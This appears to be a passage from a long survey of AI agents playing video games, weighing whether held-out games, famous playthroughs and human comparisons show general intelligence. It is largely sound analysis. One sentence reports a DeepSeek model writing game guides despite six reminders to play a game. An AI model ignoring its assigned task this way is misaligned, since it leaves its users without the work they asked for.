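The researchers repeated the exercise in Genie 3, where SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes. Its scores there often rose by 25 points or more, and it then did better on most tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised. It had evidently learned more than the layout of particular streets. Most of these tasks involved walking to an object, though, so SIMA 2 did not have to adapt the skill much.

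Once the agent had practiced in ASKA, the game was no longer a held-out environment for it. The experiment instead measures how well an agent can learn a new game by itself, which is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than a zero-shot score is. To judge how efficiently the agent learned, we would also have to count its attempts and compare them with the few hours the human players needed.

### From Genshin Impact to other games

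SIMA 2 was tested mostly on short tasks, while *Lumine* (2025), from ByteDance, reports results on whole missions. Its agent was trained only on Genshin Impact, an open-world role-playing game with real-time combat. The agent is built on Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that processes images and text. It receives five images a second, sends keyboard and mouse commands 30 times a second, and stops to reason in words only when necessary. It keeps its 20 most recent steps in memory, along with its earlier reasoning.

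Lumine learned the controls from 1,731 hours of human play, then trained on 200 hours with instructions attached and finally on 15 hours with written reasoning. After training, it completed the five-hour opening storyline of Genshin Impact. The first stage of training had included the later parts of that story. Lumine then completed a one-hour mission in a region that was in none of its training data.

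The agent played two other games with no further training. In Wuthering Waves it completed missions lasting 100 minutes, and in Honkai: Star Rail it finished the five-hour first chapter.

Both games closely resemble Genshin Impact. Wuthering Waves is another open-world role-playing game in which a small team of characters explores, climbs and fights in real time. Honkai: Star Rail comes from the same developer as Genshin Impact and has a similar style of characters, menus and quests. An agent that has learned to follow a quest marker, talk to the character there and click through the dialogue can already do much of what either game requires.

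In Honkai: Star Rail, characters take turns fighting and the player picks their moves, while combat in Genshin Impact happens in real time. Lumine's habits of dodging and striking would therefore have been little use in Star Rail. Lumine's success there suggests that it could read the options on the screen and choose acceptable ones, perhaps with help from what Qwen2-VL had learned about such games in pretraining. However, opening chapters are usually forgiving and explain new rules as they introduce them.

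*Game-TARS* (2025), also from ByteDance, trained one agent on games, ordinary computer use and web tasks, with the same keyboard and mouse actions throughout. It reports performance close to that of first-time players in 3D browser games the agent was not trained on. The range of training makes it less likely that one training game explains the result. But browser games tend to be small and quick to pick up, and, as in ASKA, a comparison with beginners gives little indication of how the agent would compare with the same people after a few minutes of learning.

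### Lumine 2

A team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore announced the successor to Lumine on 2 December 2026. It was trained on 134 games instead of one. It keeps the last 24 seconds of play in memory, plus up to 15 notes on earlier moments when it stopped to reason. It runs in real time on one consumer graphics card, which it shares with the game.

Lumine 2 finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours, compared with an average of about 27.3 hours for human players (Faisal, 2026, *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*). However, this game was not held out from training, and apparently most of the other famous titles in the results weren't either. Zou lists World of Warcraft, Black Myth: Wukong, The Witcher 3, Diablo IV and Death Stranding 2 separately from the unseen titles.

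Zou lists Honkai: Star Rail, Phantom Blade Zero and the Phantom Liberty expansion to Cyberpunk 2077 as unseen material. These three differ a good deal in how new they were. Faisal says 14 of the 35 games in the evaluation were unseen.

Phantom Liberty is an expansion of a training game, so it is closer to a new task than to a new environment. Honkai: Star Rail was new to the network, but its developers knew it because it was a test game for the first Lumine, which Tan also worked on. It therefore falls short of Chollet's standard, since the developers may have chosen training games or adjusted the agent's memory with its difficulties in mind, even unintentionally. Lumine 2 also remained strong at Genshin Impact, the game most like Star Rail. Phantom Blade Zero is the best test of generality of the three. It is by far the newest, so the agent's language model is the least likely to have been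 trained on a walkthrough of it, though the agent had plenty of experience with its genre.

The results in these games are also reported less precisely than those in Cyberpunk 2077. The agent finished the main story of Phantom Liberty, but for the other two games Zou reports strong performance and hours of meaningful progress. Faisal notes that the published material gives no success rate for each game and no count of retries. "Hours of meaningful progress" could therefore describe an agent that makes two hours of progress in two hours, or one that takes ten hours because it dies often.

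The team also measured five skills: close combat, shooting, using menus, navigation and driving. The games included Black Myth: Wukong, Counter-Strike 2, The Witcher 3 and Forza Horizon 5, according to HeadTopics' *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる*. All five skills improved as the agent trained on more gameplay. A further round of training raised scores on most tasks but lowered the score for shooting.

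At least some of these games were in the training data, so the skill tests measure how well the agent learned rather than how well it generalised. They are still useful for judging a generalist, because an overall average could have hidden the drop in shooting. The drop also shows that the skills do not all benefit from the same training. A developer who wants one network to do everything has to find a training mixture that works across all the skills, and may have to accept weaker results in some.

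Zou's analysis of the failures is more informative about general intelligence than the completion times. Zou finds that the recurring problems are in memory and in-context learning (learning from what has happened so far in the current game, without changing the weights), and that controlling the character is no longer the main obstacle. An agent needs memory and in-context learning when a game does not work as expected. An agent with good control and weak in-context learning should do well in new games as long as they resemble old ones.

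### How closely the test games resemble the training games

The table sets out what each held-out game had in common with the training and what was different.

| Agent and test | Familiar from training | New | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 in ASKA | Gathering, crafting, building, combat | Appearance, menus, managing villagers | Most attempts probably failed |
| SIMA 2 in Minecraft | The same activities, plus facts Gemini knew | Block-like appearance, crafting system | Some success at 26 of 50 tasks |
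| SIMA 2 in The Gunk | Navigation, using tools | Suction tool, dark setting, linear story | First 15 to 20 minutes, with human guidance |
| SIMA 2 in Genie 3 worlds | Walking to a named object | Photorealistic scenes | Good navigation, at first without a measured rate |
| Lumine in Wuthering Waves | Open-world exploration, real-time combat | World, characters, menus | Missions of 100 minutes |
| Lumine in Honkai: Star Rail | Style of quests, menus and dialogue | Turn-based combat | Five-hour first chapter |
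| Lumine 2 in Phantom Liberty | Controls, combat and rules of the base game | Story and locations | Main story finished |
| Lumine 2 in Phantom Blade Zero | Conventions of action games | World, enemies, moves | Hours of progress |

*SIMA 2* acknowledges that ASKA contains many of the high-level skills found in the training games, and the skills it lists cover most of what a player does in ASKA. ASKA is also a survival game about Vikings, like Valheim, one of the seven commercial training games. An agent that has learned to chop wood, open a crafting menu and build a shelter in Valheim has already practised tasks much like those in ASKA.

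People also start ASKA with experience from other games. The human participants had years of it, and a player who has finished one survival game expects the next to involve wood, stone and hunger. If this counts as intelligence in a person, it seems unfair to dismiss it in an agent. The amount of experience is also plausible for a person. Lumine's three stages total 1,946 hours, about a year of full-time work, and someone who played three hours a day would reach 10,000 hours in about nine years. These figures exclude everything the underlying language models had read and seen, but people also learn from experience outside games.

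An agent can legitimately use genre knowledge, but a fair test can still be limited in what it shows. Chollet's point about grandmasters and chess programs applies to skill across a genre as much as to skill in one game. A person who plays a new survival game well could probably learn something quite different too, but we can't assume that of an agent. Success in ASKA is good evidence that an agent could manage another survival game. Any broader claim needs evidence from games where genre conventions help less.

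Some of that evidence exists, and it favours the sceptics. In ASKA, transfer was weakest where the game differed from what the agent knew. SIMA 2 struggled with the crafting menu, which is very different from the menus in the training games, until the researchers had it practise that skill. People with no experience learned the game's mechanics within two or three tasks. The Gunk provides evidence against the sceptics, since SIMA 2 immediately understood a new device, the suction tool. But the game had put the instructions on the screen, so the agent had to read and follow them, which is a real skill but easier than discovering a rule by experiment.

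### The choice and length of tasks

Practical constraints affect which parts of a game researchers test. The testing software cannot read ASKA's internal data, so it detects success from text and colours on the screen and from the agent's key presses. This works for opening a menu or picking up a berry, because the game displays a message, but not for judging whether a village has a sensible layout or whether the player has prepared for winter. ASKA scores therefore cover only tasks whose results show clearly on the screen, and these tend to be simple, immediate actions that many games share.

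Researchers can run hundreds of short tasks and see which kinds fail, but short tasks don't show how errors build up. An agent that succeeds at 90% of individual steps will complete a chain of ten independent steps only about 35% of the time. *SIMA 2* lists very long tasks and short memory among the agent's main limitations. As a partial solution, the researchers had the larger Gemini Pro periodically process the recent video, keep a written summary and send SIMA 2 its next instruction. With this help, the agent followed a diagram showing how to build a campfire.

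Playing through a whole story tests memory and persistence, and Lumine and Lumine 2 are well ahead of SIMA 2 at it. But a story is not simply a harder version of a short task, because the player gets retries and guidance. Commercial games let the player try again after a defeat, so an agent that wins a fight one time in ten will get past it in ten attempts on average. Markers also show where to go, characters explain what to do, and designers order the challenges so that ordinary players keep going. Finishing a five-hour chapter shows that an agent can follow this guidance for five hours. It is weaker evidence that the agent could decide for itself what to do in a game without markers, such as on the first night in Minecraft.

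Lumine 2 finished Cyberpunk 2077 faster than the average player, which is some evidence that it did not spend most of its time repeating lost fights. However, the average player may have stopped for side quests or scenery, and there is no comparable figure for the unseen games.

### What a stricter test would change

The simplest improvement would be to leave out a whole genre instead of a single game. Researchers could remove every survival game from the training data, retrain the agent and test it in ASKA, then compare it with an agent trained for the same number of hours with survival games included. If the two did about equally well, resemblance to the training games would not explain the agent's success in ASKA. If the first did much worse, the size of the gap would show how much of the success came from training on the genre. Outsiders could run this test with Lumine 2, because the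 team has released its training recipe and, by Faisal's account, 8,788 hours of gameplay. It would be expensive, though, since the original training used 256 high-end Nvidia processors.

An independent examiner could also choose the games after training has finished and keep the choice secret until the test. Preferably, the games would be so new that no walkthroughs exist. This would meet Chollet's standard and prevent researchers from trying an agent in 30 games and describing at length the ones where it did best, which even honest researchers might be tempted to do.

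Researchers could also test different kinds of novelty separately within one game. They might change only the visual style of ASKA, then restore it and swap the keys, then change a rule so that campfires attract enemies at night. An agent that coped with the first two changes but kept lighting campfires at night would be good at perception and control but poor at learning from events. Commercial games rarely allow changes this deep, although Minecraft and other games that support player-made modifications do.

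The human comparison needs the least new technology. Researchers could give people and agents the same written instructions, have them play the same tasks several times, with and without a time limit, and record every attempt. The first attempt would show how much skill each already had, and later attempts how fast each learned. Testing an agent without instructions and an unmodified language model on the same tasks would show how much of a score comes from luck or general knowledge. In ASKA, for example, a score of 30% would mean much more if an agent without instructions scored 2% than if it scored 25%.

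## Language models playing well-known games from start to finish

SIMA 2 and Lumine learned to control a character from recordings of people playing. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra were not trained as game agents, but since 2025 hobbyists and companies have connected them to famous games through a harness to see whether they can finish. Success is easy to recognise, because the credits roll or the final enemy dies. It is harder to tell how much of the success is due to the model, because the harness may supply information that a human player would have to work for, and the model's training data probably included a lot of text about the game.

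### From Pokémon to Portal

In 2025 the best-known of these attempts used Pokémon, a children's role-playing game from the 1990s. Anthropic's model Claude played it live on Twitch, where it kept getting stuck and sometimes undid its own progress, according to Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra finaliza el videojuego Portal de principio a fin* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro did finish Pokémon Blue, using a harness built by Joel Zhang, an engineer who does not work for Google. People need about 26 hours to finish the game. Gemini's first run took more than 813 hours, and its second, after Zhang made some changes, took 406.5, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*.

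Some of that improvement may be luck, since there was only one run of each kind, but harness changes have had equally large effects on ARC-AGI-3. Gemini sometimes stopped using the route-finding tool in Zhang's harness for long stretches when its team was close to defeat. Prior knowledge could also mislead Gemini, which kept trying to find a tea item that exists in a later remake of the game but not in the version it was playing.

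Portal, released in 2007, is a puzzle game in which the player opens two linked holes in walls or floors and travels between them. GPT-6 Astra finished it in September 2026, in an experiment by a hobbyist known as CozyBlaze. At each step, the harness sent the model a screenshot and the character's exact position and direction of view. The model replied with a sequence of inputs, and the harness unpaused the game just long enough to carry them out. Hardwareluxx's *Nach über 23 Stunden durchgespielt* reports that CozyBlaze had switched off web search and did not intervene during play.

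The run took 23 hours and 43 minutes. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the model made 3,336 tool calls, which cost $571 at list price, and that the video lasts about two hours without the pauses. Each call therefore took about 26 seconds on average, with the game running for about two of those seconds. In the edited video, the character moves so fast and precisely that Infobae compares it to an aimbot, a program that aims for the player in shooting games. Much of that impression comes from the editing, which removes the time the model spent working out where to aim.

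Astra had to turn its plans into thousands of correct movements in a three-dimensional space, which Gemini could hardly have done in 2025. But guides to every puzzle in Portal have been online for years, and switching off web search doesn't remove what a model learned from them in training. The run therefore doesn't show whether Astra solved the puzzles or remembered the solutions. CozyBlaze also says the run should not be treated as a benchmark.

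### Four agents in Minecraft

The closest thing Minecraft has to an ending is killing the Ender Dragon. Jeff Clune, who worked on VPT, told Scientific American that killing it was an even bigger target for AI than finding a diamond. The player has to make tools, open a portal to a dangerous region called the Nether, collect materials there for twelve Eyes of Ender, find an underground stronghold and use the eyes to open a second portal. The dragon is on the other side, and ten crystals keep restoring its health.

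Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave this goal to four copies of Google DeepMind's general coding agent. Each agent wrote a short JavaScript program, such as one to walk to a certain place and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, ran the program and returned text with the character's position, health and possessions, or an error message. The agent, which never saw the game itself, then wrote the next program. Its instructions contained the objective and general advice, such as to check results and record lessons in a memory that the team shared, but no strategy for the game.

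The dragon died after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then the team had written 2,783 programs, about 22% of which ended in an error, and had died 605 times, an average of one death per player about every 11 minutes. The run up to that point cost about $520 at list prices.

The agents recovered from these failures partly by sharing what they learned. Nineteen minutes in, one agent found a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command and warned the others. All four then used a function with the fix, in 655 programs. Later an agent drowned while carrying all twelve eyes. Two agents told a third exactly where the eyes were and when they would vanish, and it picked them up with two and a half minutes to spare. One second after burning to death, another agent reported returning with valuable materials, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

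This is good evidence that a language model can pursue a goal for more than a day. The software condensed the agents' record of earlier events whenever it became too long, so they had to write down what they would need later. Their notes were good enough for them to continue.

The last stage also shows how slowly the agents put knowledge to use. They opened the final portal after about 13 hours, and the dragon then killed them 69 times. Guides to the game explain that crystals heal the dragon, so Gemini had very probably learned this in training. But the agents took nearly eight hours after opening the portal to use the fact. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that the crystals were healing the dragon and worked out how to reach them by climbing on stacked dirt.

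### Privileged information and paused time

In both runs, the model received privileged information, meaning facts about the game that a human player has to judge by eye or cannot see at all. The table lists the conditions.

| | GPT-6 Astra in Portal | Gemini 4 Argon in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent received | Screenshots, exact position, direction of view | Text on its position, health, possessions and surroundings |
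| How it acted | Short sequences of game inputs | Programs that Mineflayer carried out |
| Did time stand still? | Yes, while the model thought | No |
| Other help | No limit on thinking time | Automatic route planning, sight through solid rock, the dragon's internal state, Easy difficulty |
| Written about online | Puzzles and solutions, since 2007 | The game and Mineflayer itself, both at length |

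*EviCraft* (2026) tested how much such information matters by running agents on separate stages of Minecraft with and without the locations of their targets. Agents opened the final portal in none of 30 attempts without the locations and in 23 of 30 with them. The locations helped much less in a stage with blazes, monsters that throw fireballs, where successes rose from 2 to 7 out of 30. Agents reached their targets sooner but then died fighting, which *EviCraft* attributes to having to fight by making separate calls to a program.

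Gemini's team did not receive a map of the whole world, so it had to locate the stronghold itself. One agent threw two eyes of ender from different places, recorded the direction each flew and calculated where the lines crossed. Its estimate was 43 metres from the portal room. But Mineflayer showed the agents blocks behind solid rock, which makes mining much easier, and its plugin planned routes around obstacles that people have to find by looking. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

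More powerful tools may also make the task quicker. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools had already killed the dragon in three to four hours, on Normal difficulty rather than Easy. The two runs used different models, so the tools alone can't explain the difference in speed. Google's claim to the first autonomous completion depends on its condition that people had written no game-specific tools beyond Mineflayer.

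Pausing also matters because a model that needs 20 seconds to choose a move can't dodge a falling rock, however good its choice. Minecraft did not pause for Gemini, but each character had a program running only about 40% of the time. For the rest, the model was reading results, thinking or writing. The quick reactions came from code that the agents had written in advance, such as a program that recorded an eye's position every 50 milliseconds.

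Julian Togelius, quoted in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, calls playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode". The Portal run used images but paused the game, while the Minecraft run was played in real time without images. Lumine 2 plays in real time from the screen, after thousands of hours of training on gameplay. In the minigames that Luo and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra still depended heavily on pauses.

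### Many games under the same conditions

A famous playthrough covers one game and uses a harness built for it. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 13 models on 170 short tasks in 34 browser games, including Tetris, Pac-Man, Flappy Bird and a simple copy of Minecraft. The models received only screenshots, and the games paused while the models generated a response. The software used each game's internal data to measure the results.

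The study compared two interfaces. In one, the model controlled the keyboard and mouse directly. In the other, it chose from a list of named actions such as "move forward", and the software translated its choice into a key press or click. Five models used both interfaces and eight used only one, which makes 18 configurations. Two graduate students in computer science also did the tasks, one as a novice who had never seen the games and the other as an expert who had studied the rules and practised the controls.

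The scores are the percentage of tasks completed and the average progress towards the target. Progress is measured from the best point reached:

progress = (best score − starting score) ÷ (target score − starting score)

The table includes the five models that used both interfaces and the two with the highest progress overall.

| Player | Keyboard and mouse: completed / progress | Named actions: completed / progress |
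|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | not tested | 21.2% / 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | 20.6% / 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.4% / 38.3% | 20.6% / 39.3% |
| Seed-1.8 | 20.0% / 39.8% | 20.0% / 39.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 15.9% / 33.6% | 16.5% / 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 14.1% / 31.4% | 13.5% / 30.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.9% / 30.8% | 12.4% / 30.6% |
| Novice person | 55.3% / 64.1% | – |
| Expert person | 77.1% / 82.6% | – |

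The best model completed fewer than half as many tasks as the novice. Two people are too few to represent people in general, but the gap of 34 percentage points is large enough that a different novice would probably also have beaten the models. The models often made partial progress. In one task in the Minecraft copy, an agent collected 90% of the resources it needed and then ran out of moves.

The interface made little difference. The largest change in progress was 1.8 points, and when Ouyang and colleagues repeated the whole test ten times with two of the models, progress typically varied by about a point from run to run. This is consistent with the benefits of Mineflayer because the named actions in GameWorld are much simpler. Each stands for a single input, and the software rejects commands that bundle several steps, such as "craft a workbench". Naming the keys doesn't help a model much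 if it still has to find its own way around a wall, a task that Mineflayer's route planner handles.

Models did best at games of logic and strategy, such as Minesweeper, and at games of quick reactions, where the pauses took away much of the time pressure. They did worst at open-ended games and at simple timing tasks, such as dropping a block on a tower at the right moment. Even with the game paused, the model has to judge from a still image when a moving object will arrive.

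Ouyang and colleagues also ran two of the models without pausing the game while the model processed each step. The larger model took more than six seconds per step and completed about 17% of the tasks, slightly more than it did with pauses. The two results aren't comparable, because each attempt lasted longer when the game kept running.

These low scores are compatible with the completed playthroughs. The GameWorld models are all older than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. They also had at most 100 actions per task, usually of half a second or less, so each attempt allowed less than a minute of play. Astra used more than 3,000 calls in Portal, and an agent with that much time can make many mistakes and still finish.

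Newer tests have found some of the same weaknesses. In *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best average, 49.3%. The models handled menus fairly well but often failed to walk up to a character or object and interact with it. Having models write programs to play the games doesn't remove the problem when the programs have to read the screen themselves. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026), 13 models wrote complete controllers for 16 simple games, and their average joint score was only 0.155 out of 1. GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first at extracting the game state but came tenth at strategy.

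### What one completed run leaves open

A single success is weak evidence of reliability. A system that fails nine times out of ten can still succeed on its first attempt, and by the usual 95% standard, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. The evidence is even weaker if people try several times and publish only the attempt that worked. Faldor and colleagues report that their Minecraft run was the first they launched, which removes that worry, but they also say that one run can't show how often the setup would succeed.

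Repeated games show a model's skill better than a single win does. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that leading models now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting but at most 20% at the hardest, a difference that a video of one win would barely show. Success rates can also go out of date quickly, since the leading models could barely win at all months earlier.

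Agents can fail for reasons that have little to do with the game. In AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026), several models spent four days in June playing games they chose, without code or solvers. Claude Opus 4.6 beat twelve games. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost most of a day to a frozen computer, and a DeepSeek model wrote guides to playing games despite six automated reminders to play one.

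A completed run also can't show that an agent would learn unfamiliar rules. Gemini already knew a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer, and Faldor and colleagues say that their run does not test play in an unseen game. The agents did learn some things that were probably new to them, such as how to free a dragon that had got stuck in this particular server. They inspected the dragon's internal state and tried out remedies, which is how an agent would have to learn an unfamiliar game. But these discoveries were small, and the agents already knew the game's main rules. If they played a game with unknown rules, their shared notes would show how much they had discovered for themselves.

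### Whether doing without special training is evidence of breadth

A defender of the results can accept these objections about how well the models play and how much help they had, and still point out that the models were not built to play games. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* makes this point, noting that beating complex games used to require custom AI software. The Minecraft agents were copies of the one Google DeepMind uses for software work, with the same general instructions. Gemini's team had diamonds within two hours. According to Scientific American, DreamerV3 needed around nine days of continuous play to find one, and the resulting agent could do nothing outside Minecraft.

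The comparison with DreamerV3 is uneven, since DreamerV3 began with no knowledge and had no library to find ore for it. Some of the custom work has moved from the model to the harness. People wrote Mineflayer for Minecraft, and CozyBlaze had to modify a tool for pausing Portal. Luo and colleagues similarly conclude from their survey that broad pretraining has given models more ways to interact with games without removing the need for game-specific structure.

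A fairer comparison is with Voyager, an earlier system built on a language model that also wrote programs for Mineflayer. Its developers added a scheme for choosing tasks and a growing library of skills. The long-term achievements of Voyager and similar systems were mostly steps toward diamond tools. Gemini's agents finished the game with less help designed for Minecraft. Since Voyager used Mineflayer too, Mineflayer can't explain the difference. Having four players and a shared memory probably contributed, but the main reason must be a better general model.

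The reply is therefore partly right. If general intelligence means being able to do many things well, as Morris and colleagues define it, a model that can write commercial software and finish Minecraft has more of it than a specialist that can do only one, even if the model isn't the best at either. In the Atari comparison by Fu and colleagues, agents trained on a single game still beat the general models in most games. The Minecraft run counts for much less by Chollet's definition, because the model already knew so much about the game that it had little left to learn.

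## Comparisons with people learning an unfamiliar game

Researchers compare how fast people and machines learn by giving both the same game and recording how much play each needs to reach a certain level. In early comparisons, machines needed hundreds of times more play than people. Later studies have tried to find out how much of people's advantage comes from what they know before they start.

### Two hours of practice against 924

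In the Atari game Frostbite, the player jumps across drifting ice floes to build an igloo and must enter it before the temperature reaches zero. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) compares a professional games tester with DQN, DeepMind's agent that learned Atari games from pixels. After about 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than a tenth as much as the tester did after about two hours of practice. Improved versions of DQN later reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score, but they also needed hundreds of hours of play.

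Lake and colleagues also doubted that such an agent learns the same thing as a person. They conjectured that a competent player could switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, with little or no extra practice. DQN learns which action brings the most points in each situation, so it would need new training for a new goal. They argued that people instead learn a model of how the game works, which they can use to plan for any goal. They did not test this on players, and planning may not be the only way to change goals quickly. SIMA 2, for example, changes goals whenever its user types a new instruction, because its training covered many goals.

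The tester had also seen ice, fish and bears before, and played games for a living. DQN started with random weights.

### Taking away familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They began with a small platform game in which a robot climbs ladders and avoids enemies to reach a princess. Forty people played it without instructions and finished in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 inputs. Another forty played a version with unfamiliar textures in place of the pictures, and took about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement learning agent with a bonus for exploring needed about 4 million inputs for either version, because it had no prior knowledge of ladders or princesses to help it in the original.

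The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door without touching spikes or a pink enemy. Dubey and colleagues made versions that looked or handled differently but had the same structure, reward and shortest route. They recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played more than one. Participants knew the arrow keys were the controls, but nobody told them the goal.

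| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than original |
| Whole screen turned on its side | about 3 | more than original |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
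| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Pictures helped people guess the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. Players did even worse when the blocks were hidden among decoys, because they could no longer tell which places were worth visiting. Without any visual cues, they wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

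Dubey and colleagues checked whether the altered games were simply harder to see by running their learning agent on smaller versions of them. The agent's performance stayed about the same, except that it needed nearly twice as many inputs when similar things no longer looked alike. They attribute this exception to the agent's convolutional network, which processes similar patterns in similar ways, so even this agent had some built-in knowledge. The check is imperfect because the full game was too hard for the agent and the averages cover only training runs that succeeded.

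Hiding the visual cues made people about 11 times slower, but in the small game the agent had needed more than 1,300 times as many inputs as people. The two games differ, so we can't compare these figures directly, but visual knowledge probably explains only part of the gap. Even in the hardest version, people knew that things fall and that pressing left moves the character left. They may also learn faster for reasons unrelated to prior knowledge, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

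Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, while an agent pressing keys at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Agents that build a theory of the game

If people learn quickly because they expect a game to contain objects that interact in regular ways, an agent with the same expectations should also learn quickly. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) presents such an agent, called EMPA. Its theory of a game is a short program that specifies what each type of object does and what happens when objects of two types touch.

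EMPA starts with many theories and updates their probabilities as it plays. If the character touches a blue square and the square vanishes, theories in which blue squares are walls become very unlikely. EMPA explores by seeking out contacts whose results it can't yet predict. It plans by simulating the game under a likely theory and looking for actions that lead to a win. Across 90 Atari-style games, it learned roughly as efficiently as people, within minutes of play, and coped with new levels.

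This is good evidence that the right prior knowledge, combined with planning, can close a gap like the one in Frostbite. But EMPA received the objects directly instead of finding them in pixels, and its theories used the same kinds of rules the designers used to write the games, so the true rules were among the possibilities from the start. By Chollet's definition, these are large priors, and the agent could fail at a game with a different kind of rule.

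Language models can partly remove this restriction because they can write a theory as ordinary code. Luo and colleagues describe Twin, a system that writes a program for the unknown rules of a game, checks it against what has happened so far, and uses it to search for good moves. Another system, Code World Models, starts with the rules in plain language and some recorded play, so it has less to discover.

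### "Almost certain failure"

In a February 2026 position paper, *What can we learn about AGI from game AI?*, Julian Togelius and three colleagues argue that AI has mastered particular games but not games in general. NYU's summary gives their objections to each of the main methods. Reinforcement learning needs millions or billions of simulated plays and produces an expert only at the exact game it was trained on. The planning methods used in chess are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulation, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models have learned from text rather than from sequences of game states and actions. When they finish a famous game, they often rely on software that people built for that game.

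Popular Science quotes the paper as saying that a language model facing a game it hasn't seen will meet "almost certain failure". Togelius and his colleagues want a system that learns a new game in about the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours. They say researchers are "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" their challenge of playing the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store.

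Some of the evidence comes from Togelius's own group. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on arcade-style games written in a description language, which lets researchers produce new games and levels quickly. After updating a game benchmark for language models, Togelius said of the models in an interview, "They absolutely suck. All of them" (quoted in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*).

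The position paper makes an exception for programming, which it treats as a game with clear rules and immediate feedback that models have mastered through extensive training. This exception may weaken the argument, because a model that can program can write a program to play for it. *Game2Player* (2026) compared programs written by coding agents with models that played web games from the screen. The gaps were largest in racing games, where the programs averaged 100.0 for progress and the best screen-based model averaged 18.2, and in rhythm games, where the averages were 80.0 and 33.1. Each program played its task only once, but the agents had written it for that game beforehand, so these scores don't show how quickly the agents learned the game.

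### A hundred rebuilt games

*AI GameStore* compared models with people on adaptations of games that people choose to play. Its researchers collected top titles from Apple's App Store in 15 countries and from Steam, then kept popular ones that suited a few minutes of play and needed little specialist knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each game from a description. After automated tests, a researcher played each version and asked for corrections, over about five rounds per game. The researchers produced 100 games this way and kept 90 private to limit contamination.

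The study recruited 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes per game, and about 11 people played each game. Seven models got the same two minutes of game time. The game paused after every second while the model read a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes, then chose keys for the next second in five short steps.

Each model's overall score is the geometric mean of its scores across the games, where 100 is the median person's score in each game. The best model got 8.5. Models scored below 1 in 30–40% of games, usually scored between 10 and 30 in the others, and beat the median person in a few easy ones, so the best model didn't typically play at 8.5% of the human level.

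The geometric mean weights complete failures heavily, and the researchers counted any score below 1 as 1. Suppose a model scores 25 in 65 games and 0 in the other 35. Its ordinary average is about 16, but its geometric mean is 8.1. If the minimum were 5 instead of 1, the geometric mean would be 14.2. The models were far behind people by any of these measures, but the exact figure depends on how the researchers treated failures.

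Models did worst in games that required memory, planning or figuring out how the game works. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main cause, because results were similar in puzzles and other games that needed little precise timing. Models came close to people mostly in games that relied heavily on only one ability.

Each person played each game once, for two minutes, so the study measures how well people and models start a game and what they pick up immediately. It can't show who would be ahead after the tens of hours that Togelius and his colleagues have in mind. Some participants may also have played the original games before, since each original had at least 10,000 reviews.

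### Results from newer models

The seven models that *AI GameStore* tested all date from 2025, and the best known are Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2. Newer models have overturned the broadest version of the finding, that a model will almost certainly fail at a game it hasn't seen. Early in the history of ARC-AGI-3, no model from the biggest AI companies had reached 1%, while many people had scored 100%, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. GPT-6 Astra has since scored between about 55% and almost 100%, depending on the harness.

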